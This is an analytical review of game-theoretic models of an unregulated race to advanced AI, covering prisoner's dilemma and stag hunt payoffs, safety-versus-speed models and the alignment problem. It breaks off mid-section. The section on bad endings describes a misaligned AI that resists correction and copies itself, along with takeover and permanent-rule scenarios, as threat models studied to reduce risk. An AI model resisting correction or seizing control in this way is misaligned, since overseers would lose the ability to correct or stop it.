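# How an unregulated race to advanced AI could end, and what solving alignment would change

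## The race, the alignment problem and the three questions

An AI race is a competition among companies or states to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) before their rivals do. The race is unregulated when the developers are bound by no rules and have no enforceable agreement among themselves. Such a race matters because it could lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, and to superintelligence, a system far more capable still. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes why the step from AGI to superintelligence could be short. AI systems would do AI research and build better systems, which would then do the research even better, a process called an intelligence explosion. Some writers hold that whoever reaches superintelligence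 first could take over the world, and Rendall and colleagues warn that this possibility could itself set off an arms race.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead the race at the end of 2026, though *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026) argues that OpenAI is falling back because it lacks capital. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the developers behind them as a rotating cast of dozens of Chinese companies. Their models may trail by up to nine months, according to *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware). The race is only partly unregulated, since *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that California has proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors for AI laboratories. A fully unregulated race therefore serves as a benchmark.

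### Greedy developers

A greedy developer takes whatever step serves it best now, given what its rivals do, and ignores harm to others. This is an assumption, and no actual company fits it exactly. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) study a worst case by treating AI companies as if profit alone drove them. They say they do not find this plausible, because the people who run, fund and staff these companies care what their products do.

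Even a greedy developer has some reason to be careful. Customers may leave after a failure, victims may sue, and a large enough disaster would end the developer's own profits too. But the developer leaves out damage to third parties, which is nearly all of the damage in the worst accidents. A company also cannot pay out more than it owns, so, as Askell and colleagues point out, it may give too little weight to rare disasters that would cost far more.

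Competition weakens the remaining reasons for care. Suppose several companies are working on similar systems, and coming first is worth more than coming second. One company moves staff and money from testing to development, which improves its expected place and worsens everyone else's. The others then cut their own testing to catch up. Each company ends up in roughly the place it would have held if all had kept up their testing, but all of the systems are more dangerous. This "race to the bottom" on safety can happen without any company making a mistake.

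Askell and colleagues say the argument holds only if the first company to arrive gains at least a moderate advantage. In many markets later entrants do better, since they can copy the pioneer and learn from its errors. Speed also matters a great deal to drug companies, yet they do not race to the bottom in the same way. The most plausible explanation Askell and colleagues give is that regulation, liability and market pressure already make drug companies bear more of the cost of unsafe products. An unregulated AI race lacks regulation, and liability and market pressure work slowly and mostly after the harm has occurred.

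### Two games

Game theory, the mathematical study of strategic decisions, makes the argument more exact. Its central concept is the equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium is stable but can still be bad for every player.

The payoffs below come from the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). Two developers choose between safe and unsafe work in each round. If both work safely, each earns 1 point a round, and if both work unsafely, each earns 2. If only one works unsafely, it earns 2.4 and its rival 0.6. The race lasts nine rounds on average and has a prize of 100 points. The developers split the prize if they have behaved alike, and otherwise the unsafe developer gets it all. A developer who works unsafely throughout runs a risk, p, of losing everything. "Restrains" in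 the tables means always working safely and "races" means always working unsafely. Each cell gives A's expected points and then B's, to the nearest whole number.

With p at 30 per cent, the game is a prisoner's dilemma:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 59, 59 | 5, 85 |
| **A races** | 85, 5 | 48, 48 |

A does better by racing whether B restrains itself (85 points against 59) or races (48 against 5). B's payoffs are the same, so both race and each gets 48 points, when each would have got 59 if both had restrained themselves. A promise of restraint would not help without someone to enforce it, because each would gain by breaking the promise whether or not the other kept it.

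With p at 60 per cent, the same game becomes a stag hunt:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 59, 59 | 5, 49 |
| **A races** | 49, 5 | 27, 27 |

The name comes from a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Racing against a restrained rival now gets A 49 points, less than the 59 it would get by restraining itself too. Mutual restraint is therefore an equilibrium that no one has to enforce. Mutual racing is also an equilibrium, since a developer that holds back alone gets 5 points instead of the 27 it would get by racing. Which equilibrium they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. On these numbers, A should hold back only if it is more than about 68 per cent confident that B will do the same, which is a high level of trust between competitors.

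Only the risk differs between the two tables. When p is below about 13 per cent, both developers do better if both race, and there is no dilemma. From there to about 51 per cent the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and from about 51 to about 92 per cent it is a stag hunt. Above that, restraint is the better choice whatever the rival does. So a developer's belief about the risk can decide which game it thinks it is playing, and two developers with different beliefs may disagree. The game assumes that the risk falls only on the developer that takes it. A real catastrophe would also destroy the developer that had held back, which makes holding back alone even less attractive.

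Researchers disagree about which game describes the AI race. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states and allows the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence to exceed the benefit of winning, which makes it possible for states to pause out of pure self-interest. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find that two profit-seeking firms can sometimes sustain pacing, which means developing more slowly than they could so that safety work keeps up. They can do this because a disaster would end both firms' profits.

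Askell and colleagues observe that every change that would solve a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, while some smaller changes, such as better information about a rival's intentions, may be enough only for the stag hunt. Repeated interaction also helps, because a developer that cheats can expect retaliation later. Very rapid progress would remove much of this benefit, because rivals would have little time to retaliate if a single leap decided the race.

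### The alignment problem

In reality, the risk p has several sources. The one particular to AI is the alignment problem, which is how to get an AI system to pursue the aims that people want it to pursue. Developers train a modern system by adjusting a very large set of numbers until its outputs score well, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. More than one underlying aim can produce the same good scores, so a system may behave well in every test and still act differently in new circumstances, or when its work is too difficult for people to check. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* points out that a company calling its model aligned is giving its own judgement, without convincing proof. It also describes alignment as a matter of degree and says nobody knows how much is enough. A "solution" is therefore best understood as a method reliable enough to trust with very capable systems,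 plus good evidence that it has worked.

Alignment can mean two different aims. An intent-aligned AI reliably does what the people who control it want. A value-aligned AI acts for the good of people in general, even against its controllers' orders. If a government orders its AI to help cancel an election, an intent-aligned system draws up the plan, while a value-aligned one refuses. Developers have good reasons to try for intent alignment first. Making an AI follow instructions is easier than making it pursue the good of humanity, and an obedient system lets its makers correct their errors. An obedient system also serves whoever paid for it, which is reason enough for a greedy developer to choose intent alignment.

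*What is it to solve the alignment problem* offers a broader standard, under which people might handle the problem safely without building AI that shares their values. It also says people could avoid the problem by never building superintelligent agents, but only for as long as someone stops everyone from building them. In an unregulated race, no one is in a position to do that.

The alignment tax is the extra time and money a developer spends, or the performance it gives up, to make an AI aligned. Askell and colleagues list similar burdens of responsible development in general, including longer testing, lost revenue from products a company decides not to build, and weaker performance, such as a speed limit that makes a self-driving car safer. In a race, the extra time becomes a serious disadvantage. A developer six months ahead can spend up to six months on alignment without losing its place,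 but one level with its rival falls behind from the first day. A timely solution therefore has to exist before the dangerous systems do, and its alignment tax has to be low enough for a greedy developer to use it.

### Four bad endings

Catastrophe here means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's control over its future. A race could lead to catastrophe in at least four ways.

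People could lose control to a misaligned AI. A developer in a hurry might build a system that is more capable than its overseers and has different aims from theirs. The system would resist correction because correction would interfere with those aims. Because it is software, it could also copy itself, so AI systems could come to outnumber people as well as outthink them. Rendall and colleagues regard this loss of control as the danger that older arms races lacked, and they fault any analysis of the AI race that leaves it out.

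War or misuse can happen even when AI does exactly as people say, because they can use it to fight each other or to make something like a new biological weapon. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race makes war more likely in several ways. It speeds up the automation of weapons and leaves leaders less time to decide in a crisis. It also makes strength hard to judge, since no one can count AI capability the way they count missiles, and two sides may each believe that they would win. A state might fear that its rival's AI will soon find its missile submarines, and strike before that happens. They cite James Fearon for the opposing view that countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence's attempts to find the submarines. The dispute depends partly on the offence-defence balance, or how much cheaper or more expensive it is to attack successfully than to defend.

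Humanity could also lose its influence gradually, without a rebellion or a war. Firms, armies and governments would hand decisions to AI one at a time, because those that did would outcompete the rest. Eventually people would no longer have the knowledge or the means to take the decisions back. In *AI #197*, Zvi Mowshowitz expects very strong pressure to hand the future over to AI even if the AI is aligned. He also complains that those who say they oppose a handover have no plan for preventing one.

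Finally, one winner could rule permanently. A company, a government or a small group could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it dominate the world, and use obedient AI to keep it. Past rulers depended on soldiers and officials who could desert them, but a ruler with enough obedient machines would not need those people. The rest of humanity would lose control of its future to other humans.

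### The three questions

Three questions follow. Does an unregulated race among greedy developers lead to catastrophe? Would solving the alignment problem in time change the outcome? And would a leading developer use its systems to stop rivals from catching up?

The answer to the question about alignment depends on which ending is meant. Intent alignment, if every developer used it, would remove most of the danger of losing control to a misaligned AI. It would do little by itself to prevent war, since the weapons would work as ordered, and competition could still push people to hand over their decisions to AI. It might even make permanent rule easier, because a would-be ruler needs AI that obeys. *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* goes furthest, claiming that solving intent alignment alone could leave the total risk higher than before. Whether that is right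 depends on how large the danger of misaligned AI was to begin with, compared with the dangers that obedient AI adds. Value alignment would address more of these dangers, because a value-aligned system could refuse to start a war or install a dictator, but greedy developers have little reason to build a machine that may overrule them.

The question about the leader is connected to the other two. A leader might stop its rivals through a pivotal act, a single drastic use of powerful AI that prevents others from building dangerous AI. This would keep a reckless follower from releasing a misaligned system, but it would also put one actor in a position to rule. The act would be risky unless the leader could trust its own AI, so solving intent alignment would make it more feasible. If no leader can or will carry out such an act, the race may produce a multipolar outcome, in which several actors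 hold AI of comparable power. The main concerns would then be war and the gradual loss of human influence.

Several kinds of evidence bear on these questions. Formal models show what follows from their assumptions, and experiments show how people and language models behave in simulated races where little is at stake. The companies' conduct since 2023 is evidence about real decisions, though none has yet involved a superintelligence. War games and written scenarios reveal moves that the formal models leave out, and philosophical argument is a way to test the reasoning where no data exist. Measurements of leads indicate how much time a front-runner would have, and there are a few historical cases, such as the years when only the United States had nuclear weapons.

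## Models in which each developer chooses its level of safety once

A prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt gives each developer only two choices, to race or to hold back. Real developers can be more or less careful, and an accident with very powerful AI would also hurt those who had no part in causing it. Several models account for both facts, but still make the simplifying assumption that each developer chooses its level of safety only once.

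### A race decided by capability minus safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known of these models. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, μ, then picks a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. Only the winner's AI affects the outcome. It works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

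A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the team's "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A company that cares only about profit could have an enmity of 1 without hating anyone. If losing the race would bankrupt it, its profits are zero whether the rival's AI works or causes a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which restates the model, notes that enmity might be lower because coming first may bring only a modest advantage, and because a disaster might wreck the wider economy that the losing firms depend on.

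Suppose every team knows every other team's capability. Call the leader's advantage over the runner-up Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. Overtaking would then be worth just under s − Δ to the runner-up, since that is the chance that its own AI works. Staying behind is worth s(1 − e), the chance that the leader's AI works multiplied by what the leader's success is worth to the runner-up. The runner-up therefore stays behind as long as

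s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning. It chooses Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ/e is more than 1:

s = the smaller of 1 and Δ/e.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. A higher safety level would give the runner-up a reason to overtake. If the leader chose 0.5, for example, the runner-up could win with a safety level just under 0.2, and it would prefer a nearly 20 per cent chance of success to the nothing it would get from the leader's success. With the same lead and an enmity of 0.3, the leader chooses complete safety and there is no disaster, because the runner-up gets 0.7 by staying behind and could overtake only by accepting a chance of success below 0.7.

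The teams cannot easily agree to be safe, even when both would gain from it. For example, when enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, which gives it a payoff of 0.6 and the runner-up 0.3. If a rule forced both teams to be completely safe, the leader would still win, and the payoffs would rise to 1 and 0.5. Without the rule, the runner-up could promise to be completely safe so that the leader would be too. But the runner-up could then break its promise, overtake the leader and get almost 0.7. A leader that foresees this will not believe the promise.

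### Rivals, enmity and information

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own. The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas with μ set to 2 and rounded to the nearest whole number.

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
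|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More enmity never lowers the risk. More teams usually raise it, because the gap between the best two teams tends to be smaller, which forces the leader to take fewer precautions. When μ is 2, the average gap is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five. But more teams lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and μ is high. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 per cent to about 1.3 per cent. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

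A larger μ makes capability matter more and cutting corners matter less, so it always lowers the risk. When μ is close to zero, taking risks is almost the only way to win, and in the only equilibrium no team takes any precautions. Armstrong and colleagues think people can do little to change μ except favour research approaches that reward risk-taking less, because μ depends on the technology.

Publishing every team's capability is usually more dangerous than letting each team know only its own, which is surprising because knowing more usually helps people make better decisions. A team that knows nobody's capability has to guess what a small cut in safety would gain it. On average, cutting safety by one percentage point raises its chance of winning by only 1/μ percentage points, and the cut makes its AI more dangerous if it was going to win anyway. These two effects balance when the team's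 safety level s is μ/(en), where e is enmity and n is the number of teams. If the capabilities are public, a runner-up that is close behind knows that a small cut would win the race. The leader knows this too and cuts its own safety first. Such close races are common. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only when every team is weak, which happens less often. The order reverses when μ and enmity are both low.

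This result concerns information about capabilities, so it does not conflict with Askell, Brundage and Hadfield's point that better information about a rival's intentions can help in a stag hunt. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought real teams were close to complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard powerful AI would be to build. Companies now publish their AI systems' scores on shared tests, which moves the race towards the more dangerous case, though these scores are much rougher than the exact information about capabilities in the theoretical model.

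Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, object that the model ignores why teams invest in AI. In the model, luck determines each team's capability, so a team cannot spend more to get ahead or decide that the race is not worth entering. The formulas are therefore better evidence of the direction of each effect than of the size of the risk.

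### Players who fear destruction more than they want to win

A team with an enmity of 1 has nothing to lose, so it is not very surprising that it takes risks. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) examines a race in which every player would much rather lose than see the world destroyed.

Each player in Polborn's model decides how loosely to restrict its own technology. For AI, looseness could mean how much the system may do without human approval. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, but past an unknown threshold of looseness it causes a catastrophe for everyone. The catastrophe, which can be extinction or something milder, such as AI rapidly replacing most jobs, gives every player a payoff of −1. If there is no catastrophe, one player wins a prize worth π and the others get 0. A player with looseness x then wins with probability x^α divided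 by the sum of x^α over all players. The exponent α measures how decisive a technological advantage is. With two players, one that is 5 per cent looser than its rival wins 54 per cent of the time if α is 3, and 81 per cent if α is 30.

In this model, the chance of catastrophe depends only on the developer with the lowest level of safety, so a more cautious developer does not make the race safer. Any developer above that level can drop to it and improve its chance of winning without adding any danger. In equilibrium, all developers therefore choose the same level of safety, even if some care much less about winning. The developer that values the prize most determines that level.

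In an example from Polborn, the risk rises in proportion to looseness, and the gain from winning is a tenth of the loss from destruction. With two players, the chance of catastrophe is about 7 per cent when α is 3 and about 42 per cent when α is 30. At the higher value, each player's expected payoff is −0.39, compared with 0.05 if both had stayed within limits they knew to be safe. These figures are for the least dangerous equilibrium. There is always another equilibrium in which everyone is as loose as possible, because a player who tightens up alone lowers its chance of winning and does nothing to prevent the catastrophe. If α is high enough, this is the only equilibrium, however little the players value the prize.

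The physicist Arthur Compton faced a similar choice during the Second World War, when colleagues feared that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. At first he thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to take any risk of ending humanity, which corresponds to a π of zero. He later agreed to continue if the probability of such a catastrophe was below about three in a million. Polborn doubts that anyone could have calculated the probability so exactly. The main uncertainty was whether the physicists were using the right theory, and a hydrogen bomb test in 1954 released about two and a half times the energy calculated beforehand.

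One careful developer can probably achieve more than the model implies. In the model, all players share the same threshold, so a second system with equally loose restrictions adds no danger. Real AI systems can fail in different ways, so one more reckless developer would usually add another chance of an accident. Loosening restrictions is also free in the model. Polborn notes that if going further required expensive investment, players who cared much less about winning might stay behind.

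### Splitting an industry into more firms

Polborn finds that the risk of catastrophe is highest with two developers, at least when neither values winning more than it fears destruction. A single developer would take no risk, since it would win anyway. With many rivals, a developer that takes slightly more risk is still unlikely to beat them all, while a catastrophe would be just as fatal to it. In the example with α at 30, going from two developers to five lowers the chance of catastrophe from 42 per cent to 32 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues find the opposite in most of their cases.

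A year later, Polborn co-wrote a paper that reached the opposite conclusion. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes into speed, and AGI becomes more likely to end in "doom", the paper's word for an existential catastrophe. This model fits AI companies better than Polborn's earlier one in one important respect, because safety research and capability research need the same chips, so a company that does more of one has less left for the other. In the earlier model, a developer could be safer without using any resources.

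Their model also has a critical market size, above which firms go on racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. In a smaller market, a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI. Wioletta Dziuda explains that a firm that leaves the race will still suffer from doom if a rival causes it, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins" (quoted in UChicago Harris 2026; two of the three authors work at the school). This could explain why some heads of AI companies warn about extinction and keep building, and why they might sincerely want rules that bind everyone.

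Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but whether they make it safer also depends on the critical size. In a market with few firms they can reduce the risk, because each firm can do more safety work and still move faster, but above the critical size they increase it. Limiting the supply of chips could therefore increase the risk if only a few firms were racing.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much of the danger comes from rivalry. In the model, each laboratory devotes a fixed share of its computing power to making AI more capable. Three racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 per cent risk of a catastrophic failure or loss of control along the way. Under a single rule that set the best share for all three together, the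 same progress would take 69 months and the risk would be about 4 per cent. Adding laboratories raises the total risk in Gan's main cases.

The difference arises because the laboratories want to win the commercial prize and because each bears only part of the danger that its own speed creates. Gan attributes about 65 per cent of the extra risk to the contest for the prize, or 44 per cent if the risk at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75. Both shares are averages, because the result depends on which cause one removes first. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from measurements. Gan set the strength of the contest so that the laboratories would choose the speed that the example assumes. The model can therefore show what would follow from such a race, but not that a real race would be that fast or that dangerous.

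Gan also considers laboratories that publish all their capability findings at once. Nobody could then get ahead, so they would all slow to the pace of the common rule. Armstrong and colleagues find that it is dangerous for teams to know who is ahead, but sharing the discoveries themselves removes the lead. Companies that release their models publicly do so late and keep some of their research secret, so they get much less of this benefit.

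### Whether racing is the better choice

These models all assume that developers are already competing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, ask whether even a state that cares only about itself should compete. They start from payoffs that a supporter of racing might accept and change them in three steps. The table shows the payoff to one of two identical states in each situation.

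| Payoffs after each step | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Doubting that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The case for racing is based on a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever its rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff from 2 to 1 when both race. They argue that a race makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely and that aligning AI would prevent only one of them. Racing also weakens alignment research. A test that reveals a dangerous system is useful only if someone can stop the project, and a racing developer cannot easily stop. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation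 of AI for safety work before the next one arrives.

The payoff for racing alone falls from 4 to 3 because a small lead may not give the winner a decisive strategic advantage. Rivals could steal the leading system or attack the data centres. The payoff for holding back together rises from 3 to 5 because states that cooperate can share safety research, check on each other and punish cheating. These changes make the game a stag hunt.

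Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is no longer the dominant choice once the doubts about domination are included. That is true in the strict sense, because a state gets 3 against a restrained rival whether it races or not. But racing is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races, so a state with any doubt about its rival would race. Only the last step, which adds the benefits of cooperation, changes this. Many of those benefits depend on inspections and penalties, which an unregulated race lacks, so the payoffs without that step describe such a race better.

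They also ask readers to trust only the order of the payoffs. The order is enough to identify a stag hunt, but not to work out how much the two sides must trust each other before holding back makes sense. If the final payoffs were taken literally, holding back would make sense with only a one-in-three chance that the rival does the same.

A stag hunt can also arise without these benefits if the danger is high enough. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, compares building superintelligence with leaving it unbuilt. Suppose winning has a value of W, doom has a value of −D, and building leads to doom with probability p. If the rival holds back, building has an expected value of (1 − p)W − pD and doing nothing has a value of 0, so restraint is better when p is greater than W/(W + D). If doom is 9 times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 per cent, and if it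 is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 per cent. Some heads of AI companies have publicly put the risk at 10 per cent or more, so by their own estimates they may be in a stag hunt.

The same formula is much less encouraging for a greedy company, which counts only its own losses. If winning would earn it nine times what it stands to lose, the threshold is 90 per cent. Escaping the race through a stag hunt depends on the people in charge counting their own deaths, or everyone's, among the losses.

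### If the rival will race anyway

Supporters of racing can accept all of this and reply that the rival will race anyway, so holding back would leave most of the danger in place and let the rival win. Abraham and colleagues at RAND make a similar assumption. In their model, exactly one of two countries is sure to build AGI, and each country decides only whether to rush. Both are likely to rush when they think the benefit of being first exceeds the risk. Both may still rush when the risk looks larger, although cooperation becomes more stable.

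The forum post's game also supports the reply, because joining the race against a rival who is already building is better than staying out at any risk short of certain doom. Suppose that winning is worth 1, losing to the rival is worth −1, doom is worth −9, and the rival's project has a 10 per cent chance of causing doom. Staying out is worth −1.8 on average. Joining, with an even chance of winning, is worth −0.9. This assumes that the second project does not make doom more likely. If joining raised the risk above 20 per cent, staying out would be better. If doom were worth −99, even an increase from 10 to 11 per cent would make staying out better.

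So the reply depends on how much danger one more racer adds. Armstrong and colleagues give a reason to think it could add a lot, since a close runner-up forces a leader to drop precautions. If so, a state that believes doom is far worse than defeat should be reluctant to join even a race that has already begun. But if the danger comes mostly from the technology and would be nearly the same with one developer, the case for joining is strong.

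Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not say what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. They think such certainty is unrealistic, because a state that races makes its rival more likely to race too. In 2025 they noted that governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI and researchers were still moving between leading laboratories and countries. They concluded that no race to AGI was yet under way and that talk of an inevitable race could start one. Their evidence is mostly about governments, so it is less reassuring about companies, which can race without state money.

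### What a single choice leaves out

A game in which both sides choose at the same moment cannot represent the argument that one side's racing provokes the other. Polborn notes that if players instead choose one after another, they can avoid the outcome in which everyone is as reckless as possible, and only the least dangerous equilibrium remains.

A developer might use this by publicly committing to a slower pace. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if rivals believe the commitment, they should slow down too, and every firm can end up better off. Gan is less hopeful, finding that when one laboratory adopts the pace of the common rule, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the risk falls much less than if the rule bound everyone. Either way, the commitment has to be hard to reverse, because the developer will be tempted to speed up once its rivals have slowed.

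Developers can also learn from each other. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition can make firms release AI too early, but can also make them wait too long, because each would like a rival to test the market first. Models can include some of this learning if firms keep adjusting their speed, as in Fudenberg and Koh's work, or copy successful strategies. A minor accident could change every developer's estimate of the risk and turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, but developers who choose only once can't respond to it.

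## Models in which developers choose their speed over time

When developers can change their speed from month to month, they can watch their rivals and respond. In some of these models, the prospect of a catastrophe that would ruin everyone gives every developer a reason to slow down. In another, developers race just as hard however large the catastrophe would be. Most of this work is in preprints and drafts from 2026, so the results may change.

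### A rising safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that choose a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed) at every moment. A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. The safety threshold is the level of capability that alignment research and institutions can handle so far. It rises at a fixed speed, g, which is less than 1, so a firm at full speed eventually passes it. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits.

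A year of full-speed progress raises a firm's own profit at a rate α and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate β. If both firms race, their profits grow at α − β a year. If both advance at speed g, just keeping level with the threshold, their profits grow at only g(α − β), but they run no risk. Racing therefore adds (1 − g)(α − β) to growth each year, in return for a yearly chance of losing everything. Both firms are better off pacing when

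hazard > (1 − g)(α − β).

This holds exactly if the hazard is the same everywhere above the threshold. If the hazard rises with distance above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh use an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would give racing the same value.

Suppose α is 10 per cent a year, β is 6 per cent and g is one half. Profits then grow by 4 per cent a year if both race and by 2 per cent if both pace, so pacing is better when the hazard is above 2 per cent a year. At a discount rate of 6 per cent, a firm is worth 25 times its current yearly profit if both pace. If both race, it is worth 20 times that profit when the hazard is 3 per cent and about 33 times when the hazard is 1 per cent.

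When the hazard exceeds a second cutoff, (1 − g)α, a firm would hold back for a while even against a rival that never does. The two cutoffs divide the possible hazard levels into three regimes.

| Effective hazard | In the example | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 2 per cent a year | Only racing |
| Between the cutoffs | 2 to 5 per cent a year | Racing or pacing |
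| Above (1 − g)α | Above 5 per cent a year | Only pacing |

When the hazard is low, no promise can stop the firms from racing. A firm that always races can never fall behind, so it gets at least as much as it would if both raced, whatever its rival does. The firms are not trapped, because both prefer the race, though other people may not. If the firms race forever, disaster is certain to strike eventually, and at a hazard of 1 per cent a year there is an even chance of it within about 70 years. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits, and they note that firms that cared about the harm to society would pace at lower hazards. In this model, a shared danger slows firms that care only about profit, but only when it is large compared with the growth they would give up.

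Between the cutoffs, the game resembles a stag hunt. Both firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone. While a firm is slightly ahead of a rival that always races, its own speed determines the danger, so it can avoid the hazard by slowing to the pace of the threshold. Slowing lowers its profit growth by (1 − g)α, because its rival's progress continues to reduce its profits. Below 5 per cent a year, the safety it gains is worth less than the growth it loses. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a small leader that slows down until its rival draws level, and then races, ends up only about 1.5 per cent worse off than if it had raced throughout, but that is enough to keep a greedy firm racing.

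The starting point also matters, because the danger in this model comes from the capabilities that firms already have. If they pause, they remain exposed until the threshold catches up. With a hazard of 3 per cent in the example, two firms that are level prefer to wait if the threshold would catch up in less than about five years, and race forever if it would take longer. A hazard of 6 per cent only extends this limit to about eleven and a half years. The best chance of restraint therefore comes early, since firms that have gone far enough past the threshold keep racing even in the regime labelled "only pacing".

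### Hidden progress and slow news

The model so far assumes that each firm sees its rival's progress immediately. Real companies use new AI models internally before releasing them, and Fudenberg and Koh find that this makes pacing harder to sustain. In their extended model, a new capability stays hidden for a fixed time, then affects profits, danger and the rival's knowledge at the same time. If a firm secretly races during this period, its rival can start racing once it finds out, but this only keeps the firm's lead from growing and can never close it.

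Between the two cutoffs, pacing can therefore be sustained only if the lag is short enough. In the example, the longest tolerable lag is about nine years with a hazard of 3 per cent, but only 1.7 years with a hazard of 2.2 per cent. These limits are long because profits in the example change slowly. If all the yearly rates were ten times as high, the nine-year limit would fall to about eleven months. Above the upper cutoff, pacing can be sustained with any lag, though racing is also an equilibrium once capabilities are hidden. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator with access to the firms' unreleased models could shorten the lag.

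Armstrong and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities usually makes a race more dangerous. In their model, teams choose a level of safety only once, so a team that learns its rival is close can use that knowledge only to lower its own safety. A firm that can change its speed later can also use the knowledge to check that its rival is still going slowly, and the prospect of retaliation discourages cheating.

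In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) examine a companion model in which two firms advance at full speed until they stop for good. The danger comes only from developing the technology, so it ends when both have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where the hazard equals the proportional gain in profit from continuing alone. At that point, a firm left developing alone would prefer to stop, so each firm knows that if it stops, its rival will follow.

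Even firms that choose when to stop can run a large risk. Suppose progress adds 10 per cent a year to a firm's profit, and the hazard starts at zero and rises by one percentage point a year. The firms stop after ten years, having run a total risk of about 39 per cent. A monopolist with the same gains from progress would stop at the same point, so competition adds nothing to the danger in this case. The danger arises because each developer weighs the risk only against its own profits.

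Competition does add danger when firms are slow to observe each other's actions. A firm that stops cannot count on its rival to notice in time, and if the delay is long enough, racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium. Distrust has a similar effect. Fudenberg and Koh consider a setting where two rational firms would both prefer to stop immediately, but each firm suspects that its rival is a type that will never stop. If the suspicion is strong enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even when both firms are rational. With moderate suspicion, they may stop immediately or race to disaster.

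Faster detection can make matters worse at moderate levels of trust. Each firm wants to stop second and keep a small lead, and with faster detection it loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. Immediate stopping becomes stable again only when detection is very fast. A modest improvement in monitoring therefore might not help two companies that barely trust each other.

### A catastrophe that cancels out

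Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion about shared danger. Two players, which Tan treats as states, are close to deploying AGI. Call the value of AGI to the winner V, the chance that it works safely q, the cost of ruin to each player D, and the cost of deployment k. In a race where the winner takes everything, a player's expected payoff from deploying first is

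qV − (1 − q)D − k.

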